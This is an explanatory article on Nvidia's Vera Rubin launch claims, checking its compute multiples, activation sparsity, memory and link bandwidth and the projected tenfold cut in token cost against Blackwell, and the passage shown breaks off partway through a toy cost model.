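# Nvidia's performance and cost claims for Vera Rubin against Blackwell

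## What Nvidia claimed in January 2026, and the terms needed to read it

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's computing platform for artificial intelligence and the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia launched it on 5 January 2026 at CES, a trade show in Las Vegas, and cloud companies began renting it to customers in the autumn. The main product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs that can work as one machine. A GPU is a chip that does many multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of the work in an AI model. The CPUs supply the GPUs with data and run ordinary software. Blackwell came in two racks with the same layout, the GB200 NVL72 and the later, faster GB300 NVL72, whose GPUs Nvidia calls Blackwell Ultra.

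Nvidia attached four numbers to the launch, each a comparison with Blackwell:

- compute for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers: "up to 5x"
- compute for training, which means building the model in the first place: 3.5x
- the cost of inference: "up to 10x lower cost per token", a token being a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes
- the hardware needed to train a mixture-of-experts model, a design explained below: "4x fewer GPUs"

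Nvidia (2026) led its press release with the cost and GPU-count figures. It compared Rubin with "the NVIDIA Blackwell platform" without saying which Blackwell rack it meant. The compute multiples come from a separate technical post, published the same day by Kyle Aubrey, Nvidia's director of technical marketing. The "5x" in the press release refers to the power efficiency and uptime of a network switch. Aubrey gave figures for peak compute, the most a chip can do, in petaflops (PF). A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. He put a Blackwell GPU at 10 PF for both inference and training, and a Rubin GPU at 50 PF for inference and 35 PF for training.

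The compute claims are chip specifications, and readers can check the ratios by dividing 50 by 10 and 35 by 10. The cost and GPU-count claims are projections for whole racks doing a particular job. Aubrey derived the cost figure from one open model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, processing long inputs, and the GPU count from a hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model that has to finish training in a month. A different job would give a different number, and in January no customer had a rack to test either projection.

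Nvidia has since kept some of its January qualifiers and dropped others, so the January wording is the safer one to hold it to. On its product page, Nvidia now names the GB200 NVL72 as the baseline and labels the GPU-count comparison "Projected performance subject to change". The note under the cost comparison omits "projected" and reads "LLM inference performance subject to change". Above that note, Nvidia promises "one-tenth the cost per million tokens" without "up to". In a July blog entry, it kept "up to" for tokens per megawatt but dropped it for cost in the same sentence.

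### Three or 3.5, seven or ten

Some coverage of the launch gives other multiples. "Three times" for training is 3.5 rounded down. Most of the trade press reported the training figure correctly, including ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026). Briefly's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin AI computing platform at CES 2026* (2026) excerpts a report by The Verge that gives a fivefold gain in training compute. That appears to be a mistake, since five is Nvidia's multiple for inference.

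The sevenfold cut in token cost is harder to dismiss, because it seems to have come from Nvidia too. The analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) reported in *NVIDIA CES 2026* that management promised "7x lower token cost for large MoE inference at equivalent latency" during the company's question sessions for analysts. The Verge also reported a cut to one-seventh, from a press briefing that the Nvidia director Dion Harris gave before the keynote. The press release gave "up to 10x" on the same day. Neither Bajarin nor The Verge gives a model, text length or speed for the sevenfold figure, so it cannot be checked, whereas the tenfold figure comes with a workload. It is plausible, though only a guess, that both figures describe the same curve, with ten its highest point and seven a more ordinary one.

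A few other figures come from different comparisons. ServeTheHome relayed a claim of eight times the inference performance per watt. According to Glenn Lockwood's online notes, Nvidia promised at its own conference in 2025 that the new rack, then called NVL144, would have 3.3 times the performance of the GB300 rack. That name counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU package separately, but the rack had 72 GPUs, as it does now. The "35x" on the product page is for a Vera Rubin rack working alongside racks of another chip, the Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia added to the platform only in March 2026.

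### What a rack does in training and in serving

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. GPUs predict the next token by multiplying the text, which is also turned into numbers, by these parameters. In training, the operator spreads the model and the training text over many racks, often thousands of GPUs. Each GPU runs its share of the text through its share of the model, measures the error in the predictions and calculates how the parameters should change. The GPUs then exchange these corrections, add them up, adjust the parameters and repeat the process with new text. Real jobs reach only a fraction of peak compute, called their utilisation, partly because a GPU does no useful work while it waits for another's results.

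The links between GPUs therefore matter almost as much as the GPUs. Nvidia's current specification gives each Rubin GPU 3 TB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection within a rack, and 0.45 TB/s over the network between racks. Work that fits on the 72 GPUs of one rack does not need to use the slower network.

To serve a finished model, the rack keeps the parameters in memory and answers many users at once. For each answer, the GPUs first read the user's input (prefill), then generate the output one token at a time (decode), since each new token depends on the ones before it. Ian Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, calls these the "prompt-reading and answer-writing steps" and notes that an operator can scale them separately. Separate scaling is useful because the two phases strain different parts of the chip.

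Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, all used for every token and stored at half a byte each, for a total of 20 GB. To write one token for one user, the GPU has to read all 20 GB from its memory, which takes 2.5 milliseconds at a Blackwell GPU's 8 TB/s. The arithmetic for that token is about two operations per parameter, or 80 billion operations, which takes 8 microseconds at 10 PF. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, so making them five times faster would make almost no difference to the user. Increasing the memory bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s would cut the read time to about one millisecond.

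When the same GPU processes a 32,000-token input, all the tokens are available at once, so it can read the parameters once and apply them to every token. The arithmetic takes about 2.6 quadrillion operations, or a quarter of a second at peak speed, while reading the parameters from memory takes only 2.5 milliseconds. More compute therefore speeds up prefill nearly in proportion. The claim of "five times the inference compute" applies to prefill, and to decode only when enough users share the GPU to keep its arithmetic units busy.

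During prefill the GPUs also store intermediate results, called keys and values, for every input token so that they don't have to reprocess the text each time they generate a new one. This KV cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Bajarin describes it as too big for the GPU's own memory in long agent sessions and needed too quickly for ordinary network storage. At CES Nvidia announced a separate storage system for the cache and claimed 5x the tokens per second of traditional storage, a gain unrelated to the 5x in compute.

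### Mixture-of-experts models and number formats

Both of Nvidia's projections concern mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Much of an MoE model consists of blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, as Bajarin notes, has 384 experts and uses eight per token. Using only a few experts saves most of the arithmetic but no memory, because all of them must stay loaded in case the next token needs them.

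Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they take up half a terabyte, more than one GPU's memory can hold, so the operator spreads the experts over many GPUs. Every token then has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and the results have to come back, layer after layer. The traffic is bursty and can run between any pair of GPUs, and Bajarin points out that it can become the limiting factor for the whole rack. Faster links therefore help an MoE model in a way that they mostly would not help a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Many leading models are MoE models, so the choice of workload is reasonable, but a buyer with a dense model should not expect the same multiples.

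Every compute figure also depends on a number format. Computers can hold a parameter in 16 bits, in 8, or in 4, with less precision at each step down, and a chip gets through short numbers faster. Nvidia gives the Rubin GPU 4 PF at 16 bits, 17.5 PF at 8 bits and 35 PF in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, in which small groups of values share a scale factor to limit the loss of accuracy. The same chip is almost nine times as fast in one format as in another. A comparison between generations means something only if both sides use the same format, and the launch figures do: all of them are NVFP4. (The 50 PF for inference is still a different kind of number from the 35, since Nvidia labels the larger one "sparse" and the smaller "dense".)

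### Throughput against interactivity

The standard way to use the arithmetic units that sit idle in the worked case is to serve many users together. If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, one read of the parameters can serve all of them. Throughput, the total number of tokens the system produces per second, rises almost a hundredfold at first. But the GPU must also read each user's KV cache at every step, and the arithmetic and the traffic between GPUs grow too. Each step then takes longer, so each user sees text appear more slowly. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives.

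An operator can run a cheap service shared by many users or a faster, more expensive one. The range of choices forms a curve on which throughput falls as interactivity rises. Aubrey gives the example of a "thinking" model that may write 8,000 tokens for one reply, so at 50 tokens per second the user waits 160 seconds.

The gap between two racks' throughput curves varies with interactivity. At low interactivity, both racks are busy and the newer one's throughput is higher by a moderate factor. Near the highest speed the older rack can reach, its throughput falls towards zero, so the ratio can become very large even if the newer rack's throughput is unremarkable. The operating point is the interactivity at which the ratio is measured. "Up to 10x" is the ratio at a favourable operating point, and Aubrey acknowledges that the advantage is greatest at the speeds interactive agents need. Cost per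 token also depends on the operating point, because it is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the tokens produced in that hour.

### The three GPUs side by side

Rubin needs two columns here, because Nvidia has lowered some of its specifications since January.

| Per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin, as announced | Rubin, current specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak NVFP4 compute, inference | 10 PF | about 15 PF | 50 PF | 50 PF |
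| Peak NVFP4 compute, training | 10 PF | about 15 PF | 35 PF | 35 PF |
| Memory | about 190 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Maximum power | about 1,200 W | about 1,400 W | undisclosed | 2,300 W (press report) |

The GB300 compute figure is back-calculated from Vera Rubin figures in two ways, which agree. Buck says the Vera Rubin machines at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have 2.3 times the GPU compute of its GB300 machines, and 35/2.3 is 15.2. Nvidia earlier promised a Rubin rack of 3,600 PF, 3.3 times the GB300 rack, which also gives 15.2 PF per GB300 GPU. The same method gives the GB300 bandwidth figure, since AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026) reports 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of GB300, and 19.2/2.4 is 8.

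For a buyer whose alternative is a GB300 rack, the comparison therefore starts from 3.3x for inference compute and 2.3x for training compute. The launch claims use the first Blackwell as the baseline, which doesn't make them false, but GB300 systems were already on the market.

Lockwood's notes list 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the design Nvidia showed in 2025. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia then raised its target to 22 TB/s to catch up with a competing chip from AMD. SemiAnalysis also heard that the memory makers were struggling, and it expected the first shipments to be nearer 20 TB/s. The current figure is slightly below that. The gain over Blackwell has fallen from 2.8x to 2.4x in memory bandwidth and from 2x to about 1.7x in link bandwidth, while peak compute is unchanged. Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth and MoE models on link bandwidth, so the cuts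 affect the parts of the chip that matter most to the tenfold cost claim, which Nvidia has not changed.

The power figures are the least well sourced in the table. ServeTheHome noted at the launch that Nvidia had not disclosed the Rubin GPU's power consumption, and the current specification sheet still omits it. The Blackwell values are the commonly quoted maximum ratings. For Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the limit by 500 W to 2,300 W. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data center includes 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which leaves 2,500 W per GPU to power the GPU and everything else. If each GPU drew 2,300 W, only 200 W per GPU would remain for CPUs, networking and cooling, so the GPUs in the plan presumably run below their limit most of the time.

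If the reported figure is right, peak compute per watt is about 2.6 times that of GB200 for inference and 1.8 times for training. Both are far below the eightfold gain per watt that ServeTheHome relayed, so the eightfold figure must be a result for some workload, like the tenfold one, and cannot be a chip specification.

### "Full production" and the first customers

In the January press release, Nvidia wrote that Rubin "is in full production" and, in the same sentence, that products would come from partners in the second half of 2026. At most, "full production" described the chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had all six chips back from the factories and was running workloads on them, and that it expected volume production of the racks in the second half of the year. ServeTheHome reported that the hardware was not shipping and that engineers were still bringing systems up in Nvidia's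 labs. Nvidia's product page has "now in full production" at the top and, further down, a notice that Vera Rubin "is ramping into full production".

Large cloud companies were receiving Vera Rubin systems by 17 June, according to *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026). *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by 22 July, and that production was still increasing.

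Cloud companies had Vera Rubin racks running before customers could generally rent them. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, had its first customer cluster working in early September, for the software company Cognition. On 1 October, almost nine months after the launch, it announced that the racks were available in its cloud (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). Google Cloud scheduled general availability in Europe for November (ServerNews, 2026, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*), and AWS opened its machines to all customers on 1 December. Many buyers will have to wait longer. Bajarin's impression from CES was that Nvidia's talks with customers about Rubin were already about 2027.

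## Checking the compute figures: five times for inference, 3.5 times for training

Aubrey's launch figures give Rubin 50 PF for inference and 35 PF for training. Blackwell has 10 PF for both. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), but Nvidia counts the multiplications differently for each. The 35 PF figure is for dense compute, in which the chip carries out every multiplication, while the 50 PF figure is sparse, meaning it assumes the chip skips some. Aubrey did not use these labels. His only note on the 50 PF figure was "Transformer Engine compute", after the part of the chip that does the skipping. Nvidia added "sparse" in the small print of its June datasheet.

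### Where the 35 petaflops come from

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, trace the dense figure to three changes from the GB200. The chip has 224 processing units instead of 160. The tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices) in each unit do 32,768 4-bit multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, twice as many as before. The clock runs at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90. Each step counts as two operations, so the peaks are:

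- Rubin: 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion = 34.9 PF
- GB200: 160 × 16,384 × 2 × 1.90 billion = 10.0 PF

The 3.5x figure therefore describes the hardware accurately. To multiply two matrices, a tensor core multiplies the numbers in a row of one by the matching numbers in a column of the other and adds up the products, one slice of the row at a time. The doubling comes from making these slices twice as long. Nvidia gives the example of a multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell and two on Rubin. GB300 had already made half of this increase in length. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) lists slices of 96 numbers for GB300 and 128 for Rubin, which implies 64 for the original Blackwell. That fits GB300's peak of about 15 PF, which is one and a half times that of GB200.

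Clock speed is the only term in the product that an operator can change. Chu and colleagues describe two default power settings for the Rubin GPU, 1,800 W and 2,300 W. The higher setting raises the rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. Nvidia's 35 PF figure is presumably for the higher setting, so a cloud company that chooses the lower one gives up a little peak compute to save a lot of power.

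### How the chip gets from 35 to 50

The matrices in a language model hold weights and activations. Weights are the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results the GPU computes from the user's text, so they differ with every input. Nvidia's "adaptive compression" keeps two activations in each group of four and treats the other two as zero while the model is running. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the sum, so the tensor core can skip half the multiplications and run at twice the rate.

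In July Nvidia described how this works in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it:

1. The GPU compares the current token with every earlier token and gives each a score. It does this step in full.
2. As the scores leave the tensor core's own memory, the hardware keeps two out of each four and records which positions it kept.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It now has half as many scores to process.
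4. The GPU multiplies each share by the stored information about its token and adds up the results, skipping the tokens it dropped in step 2.
5. The output has the same layout as before, so nothing else in the model has to change.

Nvidia's earlier two-in-four scheme, available from its Ampere chips of 2020 onwards, applied to weights. A developer could delete half of a model's weights, a process called pruning, and then retrain the model to recover accuracy. According to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used it. Chu and colleagues largely agree, saying that the rigid pattern reduced accuracy too much, especially in short number formats, and that the feature's main use was to double the figures in Nvidia's marketing. AMD dropped the scheme for the shortest formats on its MI355X chip to save silicon. Activation sparsity avoids the worst of these problems because the chip selects which activations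 to drop for each input. All the weights stay in place, and the developer does not have to retrain the model.

If every multiplication ran at double speed, though, the peak would be 70 PF. Nvidia lists 50, and neither its July post nor its specification table shows the calculation. One way to arrive at 50 is to run 60% of the arithmetic at double speed and the rest normally. The job then takes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of the original time, and 35/0.7 is 50. This is a reconstruction, and the real reason may be something else, such as a power limit. The attention procedure above would peak at only about 47 PF, because steps 1 and 4 involve about the same amount of arithmetic and only step 4 speeds up, so the pair takes 0.75 of the original time. To reach 50, an operator has to use the shortcut in other layers too.

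### Accuracy, and whether anyone uses it

In February, Chu and colleagues described an engine that finds and skips only the zeros already in the data. This would leave the model's answers unchanged, but the speedup would depend on how many zeros there were. According to the July descriptions, the chip instead drops two of every four values whether or not they are zero, so the speedup is predictable but the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

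How much is lost depends on the scores. Softmax gives each token a share proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Suppose four scores are 6.1, 4.8, 0.3 and −1.2, and the chip keeps the largest two. The two it drops would have held 0.3% of the group's total, a negligible loss. If the scores are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the dropped pair would have held 45%. Even that may not matter if the whole group has little weight compared with the rest of the text. Trained models often concentrate their attention on a few tokens, and Nvidia is presumably relying on this.

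In July, Ibarra and colleagues found that Nvidia had published no accuracy data, and they thought that throwing away half the attention scores was "not obviously free". The first Vera Rubin benchmark, which CoreWeave ran on the DeepSeek R1 model, did not appear to use the feature.

Nvidia presented data a month later at Hot Chips, a chip conference. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia showed benchmark scores for a large Qwen3.5 language model, measured on Rubin hardware, in which the sparse results tracked the dense ones. It also showed two near-identical portraits from an image model, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". Nvidia said that the shortcut works in the model's other large layers as well as in attention, that most models need no fine-tuning, and that operators turn it on with a flag in the serving software.

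This answers the July complaint in part, but the evidence comes from Nvidia itself and covers very few models, and the feature is off unless the operator turns it on. Chu and colleagues reported in February that many engineers doubted it would work well, and thought it possible that the 50 PF was "purely marketing". A buyer can check this cheaply by running their own evaluation with the feature on and then off. Until then, 35 PF is the safer figure for inference as well.

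Sparsity can also affect a comparison when the headline doesn't mention it. In its June datasheet, Nvidia promises that the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight Rubin GPUs, will have ten times the throughput of the equivalent B200 server. According to the note underneath, this projection is based on sparse computation for Rubin and dense computation for the B200. Nvidia's notes for the NVL72 rack don't specify whether the computation is sparse or dense.

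### The same chip against other baselines

Two sources support the GB300 figure of about 15 PF. Chu and colleagues say that GB300 added 50% to Blackwell's dense 4-bit compute and left the sparse figure unchanged. An online comparison by Andy Sun lists the GB300 rack at 1,100 PF of dense 4-bit compute and 360 PF at 8 bits, or about 15 and 5 PF per GPU. GB300 was therefore faster than GB200 only in dense 4-bit arithmetic.

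| Peak compute per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Gain over GB200 | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, Rubin sparse, Blackwell dense | 10 PF | 15 PF | 50 PF | 5x | 3.3x |
| 4-bit, all dense | 10 PF | 15 PF | 35 PF | 3.5x | 2.3x |
| 4-bit, all sparse | 20 PF | 20 PF | 50 PF | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| 8-bit, all dense | 5 PF | 5 PF | 17.5 PF | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| 16-bit, all dense | 2.5 PF | 2.5 PF | 4 PF | 1.6x | 1.6x |

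The claim of five times the inference compute comes from the top row, the only one that divides a sparse figure for Rubin (50 PF) by a dense figure for Blackwell (10 PF). This comparison is defensible if activation sparsity preserves accuracy. Blackwell's sparse 20 PF required a pruned model, which almost nobody had, whereas Rubin's 50 PF is supposed to work on unmodified models, so 50 against 10 compares what customers could use. If accuracy suffers, the inference gain is 3.5x, the same as for training. The 3.3x that Nvidia promised over the GB300 rack in 2025 has the same flaw, since it divides a sparse 3,600 PF by a dense 1,100 PF.

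The training claim holds up better than the inference claim. For 8-bit training, the gain is 3.5x over either Blackwell rack. In NVFP4, the format Nvidia used for the claim, the gain over GB300 is only 2.3x. In 16 bits it is 1.6x, because Nvidia widened the tensor cores for the shorter formats and left the 16-bit circuits unchanged. These ratios compare peak throughput and don't account for utilisation.

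The speedup is larger if the number format changes along with the chip. Moving from 8-bit work on GB200 to dense 4-bit work on Rubin raises compute from 5 PF to 35 PF, a sevenfold gain, but switching formats on the GB200 alone would double it. The speedup is also larger if the baseline is slower. For the eight-GPU server, Nvidia advertises four times the NVFP4 training compute of the B200 version, although the Rubin GPU is still rated at 35 PF, so the B200 in that server must deliver only about 9 PF.

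### Memory and links grew less than compute

Even at launch, Nvidia promised smaller gains in memory bandwidth (2.75x) and link bandwidth (2x) than in compute, and it has since lowered both figures.

The 22 TB/s figure depended on unusually fast memory. Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of the memory that sits beside the GPU. Each stack has 2,048 data lines, and with each line running at 10.8 billion transfers per second, the eight stacks deliver 22 TB/s. Chu and colleagues explain that this rate is well above the industry standard. The current specification of 19.2 TB/s requires about 9.4 billion transfers per second on each line.

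In June and July, Nvidia was still publishing a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s per GPU. On 31 October Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that the company had quietly edited the specification sheet. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, the rack's total memory bandwidth went from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s and its NVLink bandwidth from 260 to 216 TB/s. Bandwidth between racks, however, rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. The eight-GPU server's memory bandwidth fell further than the rack's, by 26%, to about 16 TB/s per GPU, barely twice Blackwell's.

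Nvidia may have been using the lower memory figure internally for some time. At Hot Chips in August, Nvidia described a 100-megawatt data center with 2 million PF of sparse compute and 800,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. At 50 PF per GPU, that implies 40,000 GPUs with 20 TB/s each. At 22 TB/s each, the total bandwidth would have been 880,000 TB/s.

So, by the official specifications, shipped parts do not reach 22 TB/s. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), citing ServeTheHome, describes the reduced figures as final. The ratios to use are 2.4x for memory and 1.7x for links, though the 2.4x compares peak bandwidths that real software won't quite reach.

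### Why prefill follows compute and decode follows bandwidth

The table extends the earlier example of a dense 40-billion-parameter model, with 20 GB of weights to read and 80 billion operations per token, to all three chips and to larger batches. It gives the reading time or the arithmetic time, whichever is longer, assuming that every chip runs at its dense 4-bit peak and that Rubin reads memory at 19.2 TB/s.

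| Job | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Gain over GB200 | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one token each for 32 users | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 2.4x | 2.4x |
| Decode, one token each for 400 users | 3.2 ms | 2.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 3.1x | 2.4x |
| Prefill, 32,000 input tokens | 256 ms | 171 ms | 73 ms | 3.5x | 2.3x |

With 32 users, the gain equals the ratio of bandwidths, and in prefill it equals the ratio of compute. If activation sparsity delivered its full 50 PF, the prefill time would fall to 51 ms, a gain of 5x over GB200 and 3.3x over GB300. The decode rows would not change, because the GPU has to read just as many weights when activations are dropped.

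The figures in the last column vary less than Nvidia's marketing suggests. From GB300 to Rubin, dense 4-bit compute and memory bandwidth grew by almost the same factor, so both phases speed up by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. The "five times" figure applies to one phase, compares Rubin with the older rack, and assumes an optional feature is switched on.

Real decode depends even more on memory than the table suggests. Rubin needs about 450 tokens in a batch before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. In Kimi K2 an average expert receives one token in 48 (eight of 384), so the rack needs nearly 22,000 tokens in each step to reach that point for the experts. That is about 300 users per GPU. Larger batches don't reduce the KV cache reading per user, since each cache serves one user. Nvidia describes decode as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". Peddie (2026), in *Rubin makes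 inference a rack probem*, warns buyers that if they compare only peak arithmetic they will miss what determines each user's speed.

Prefill, by contrast, leaves expensive HBM underused, according to SemiAnalysis, which is why Nvidia planned a separate prefill chip with cheaper memory, the Rubin CPX.

Prefill speeds up as much as the tensor cores only if its other steps do too. For long inputs, the step most likely to lag is softmax, which requires exponentials that the tensor cores cannot calculate. Nvidia says that each of Rubin's processing units computes exponentials twice as fast per clock tick as Blackwell's in 32-bit precision and four times as fast in 16-bit. With the extra units and the faster clock, the gains for the whole chip are 3.5x and 7x, enough for softmax to keep up. GB300 already had the first doubling, however, so the gains over it are 1.75x and 3.5x. Attention code that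 still computes its exponentials in 32 bits could therefore fall short of the 2.3x in the table.

### Three-bit weights

If reading the weights limits decode, storing them in fewer bits should help. Ibarra and colleagues describe a new Rubin mode that does this, though the launch figures don't use it. The mode stores each weight as three bits, which give a position in a table of eight ordinary 8-bit numbers. Each block of 512 weights shares one table. If the stored position is 5, the tensor core looks up entry 5 and multiplies by that. The lookup happens inside the multiplication, so the GPU never has to unpack the weights into memory first.

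A table takes 64 bits. Shared among 512 weights, it adds an eighth of a bit to each, for a total of 3.125 bits per weight. NVFP4 needs about 4.5, including its scale factors, so the new format cuts the bytes to be read by a factor of 1.44. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. For decode with few users, multiplying 1.44 by the 2.4x gain in bandwidth gives a gain of nearly 3.5x over either Blackwell GPU running NVFP4.

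With the 3-bit format, the tensor core multiplies at the 8-bit rate after the lookup, which is half the speed of dense NVFP4. In the 40-billion-parameter example, the 3-bit format is faster overall for batches of up to about 250 tokens and slower above that. It would suit a fast service with few users per GPU, but it would slow prefill.

The effect on accuracy is not yet known. Developers can choose any eight values for a table, so they can place them where a block's weights cluster, which a fixed 4-bit format does not allow. But each table covers 512 weights, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well developers fit the tables and whether they keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

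### What ordinary code might gain

Nearly all of these ratios assume software written for the chip. In January, Chuan Li (2026) hypothesized in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, based on intuition, that without such software the new rack would be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the GB300 rack on most "out-of-box" workloads. Li reasoned that everyday work should run about 1.6 times as fast because Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors, and that jobs limited by communication might run twice as fast because it has twice the link bandwidth. Li expected larger gains in three cases: NVFP4 code tuned for Nvidia's Transformer Engine, work limited by memory bandwidth, and large models spread over many GPUs. Li also suspected, correctly, that Nvidia's multiples used the older Blackwell as their baseline.

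The estimate still holds for the code Li had in mind, since the 16-bit gain of 1.6x and the revised link gain of 1.7x are both within the range. It looks too low for 8-bit work, where the peak rose 3.5x, and for decode, where even unmodified code should get much of the 2.4x gain in bandwidth. In the first serving tests, which used heavily tuned software, Rubin's lead over GB300 per megawatt was also close to 2x at low interactivity and grew as interactivity increased.

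Moving from Hopper to Blackwell forced engineers to rewrite their kernels, the low-level programs that run on the GPU. Ibarra and colleagues report that Blackwell kernels run on Rubin unchanged, but that engineers will have to retune or rewrite them to get close to the chip's peak performance.

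## Checking the tenfold cut in token cost: the workload and speed it assumes

Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, at as little as a tenth of the cost per token, but no part of the Rubin GPU is ten times as fast as its Blackwell counterpart. Memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high on the current specification, and compute is 5 times as high even on the sparse figure. Much of the difference between these hardware gains and the tenfold projections comes from the speed Nvidia assumes when it compares the two racks.

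### What Nvidia specified and what it left out

The projection is for Kimi-K2-Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that reasons at length before it answers. Each request has 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The baseline on Nvidia's product page is the GB200 NVL72. Aubrey claims up to ten times the throughput per megawatt at "comparable user interactivity" but doesn't say what speed that is. The only speed he mentions is 50 tokens per second per user, which he calls conventional and considers too slow.

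The workload is a fair one for a reasoning model, though coding agents send much longer inputs. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports a median input of 140,000 tokens in recorded coding sessions. Nvidia also used the tenfold figure more loosely from launch day, when Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* applied "up to 10x" to a product line that includes an eight-GPU server, without naming a model or a speed.

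A buyer who wanted to reproduce the result would need several things that Nvidia did not publish:

- the price of each rack, the number of years over which Nvidia spreads it, and the price of electricity
- the utilisation each rack achieves, and whether it always has enough users
- the software version and date on each side
- the number format, and whether either rack uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step
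- how the GPUs are split between prefill and decode, and whether the cost includes reading the input

Any of these could change the answer a lot. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that speculative decoding lets a provider serve Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast at about the same cost per token. A Blackwell baseline without it would top out far below the speed Blackwell can actually reach.

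The factor by which the cost per token falls is the gain in throughput divided by the increase in hourly cost. By Ibarra and colleagues' estimates of ownership costs, an hour of a Rubin GPU costs 1.9 times as much as an hour of a GB200 GPU. Each Rubin GPU would therefore have to produce about 19 times as many tokens per hour to cut the cost per token tenfold.

Aubrey also gives two different measures for his throughput chart, tokens per megawatt in the caption and tokens per second per GPU in his text description of the vertical axis. If the reported power limit is right, a Rubin GPU can draw about 1.9 times the power of a GB200 GPU. A tenfold gain per megawatt would then be about 19-fold per GPU, while a tenfold gain per GPU would be only about fivefold per megawatt. He probably meant tokens per megawatt, since that fits the cost claim.

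### Reading the two charts

Aubrey's first chart plots throughput against interactivity, with one curve for each rack. Both curves fall from left to right, and the GB200 curve falls sooner. The second chart plots cost per million tokens against latency, the time a user waits for the output. Faster services are on the left of this chart rather than the right, because their latency is lower. If latency here means the time to write the whole 8,000-token reply, 50 tokens per second is at 160 seconds and 150 tokens per second is at 53 seconds.

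A reader can compare the racks by dividing one curve by the other at a chosen speed. "Up to 10x" is the largest such ratio, or at least the largest Nvidia chose to report. It may not occur where the gap between the curves looks widest. On a throughput chart with a linear scale, two curves near the bottom can look close together even if one is ten times as high as the other. The difference is easier to see on the cost chart, because very low throughput means a very high cost per token.

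Changing how fast a single system serves each user can change the cost per token by more than the tenfold gap between the racks. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. Users got text about ten times as fast, but each token took about 30 times as much GPU time.

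### A toy model of the gap

A simple calculation shows how a modest hardware gain becomes a large ratio. Erdil treats the time for one decode step as a fixed delay plus the time to read weights and KV caches from memory, as long as arithmetic is not the bottleneck. During the delay the GPUs start programs and wait for messages from one another, and faster memory does nothing to shorten it. An operator who promises users a certain speed has thereby set the length of a step, and can work back to the number of users who fit into it:

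*users per GPU = ((step time − fixed delay) × bandwidth − weights) / KV cache per user*

The inputs are round numbers, chosen to resemble Nvidia's workload:

- The fixed delay is 4 ms on both GPUs. Erdil's formula, which uses timings from Nvidia's older H100, gives nearly 5 ms for a model with 61 layers on 72 GPUs.
- Each GPU holds 14 GB of weights. This is Kimi K2's half a terabyte divided among 36 GPUs, with the other 36 in the rack doing prefill.
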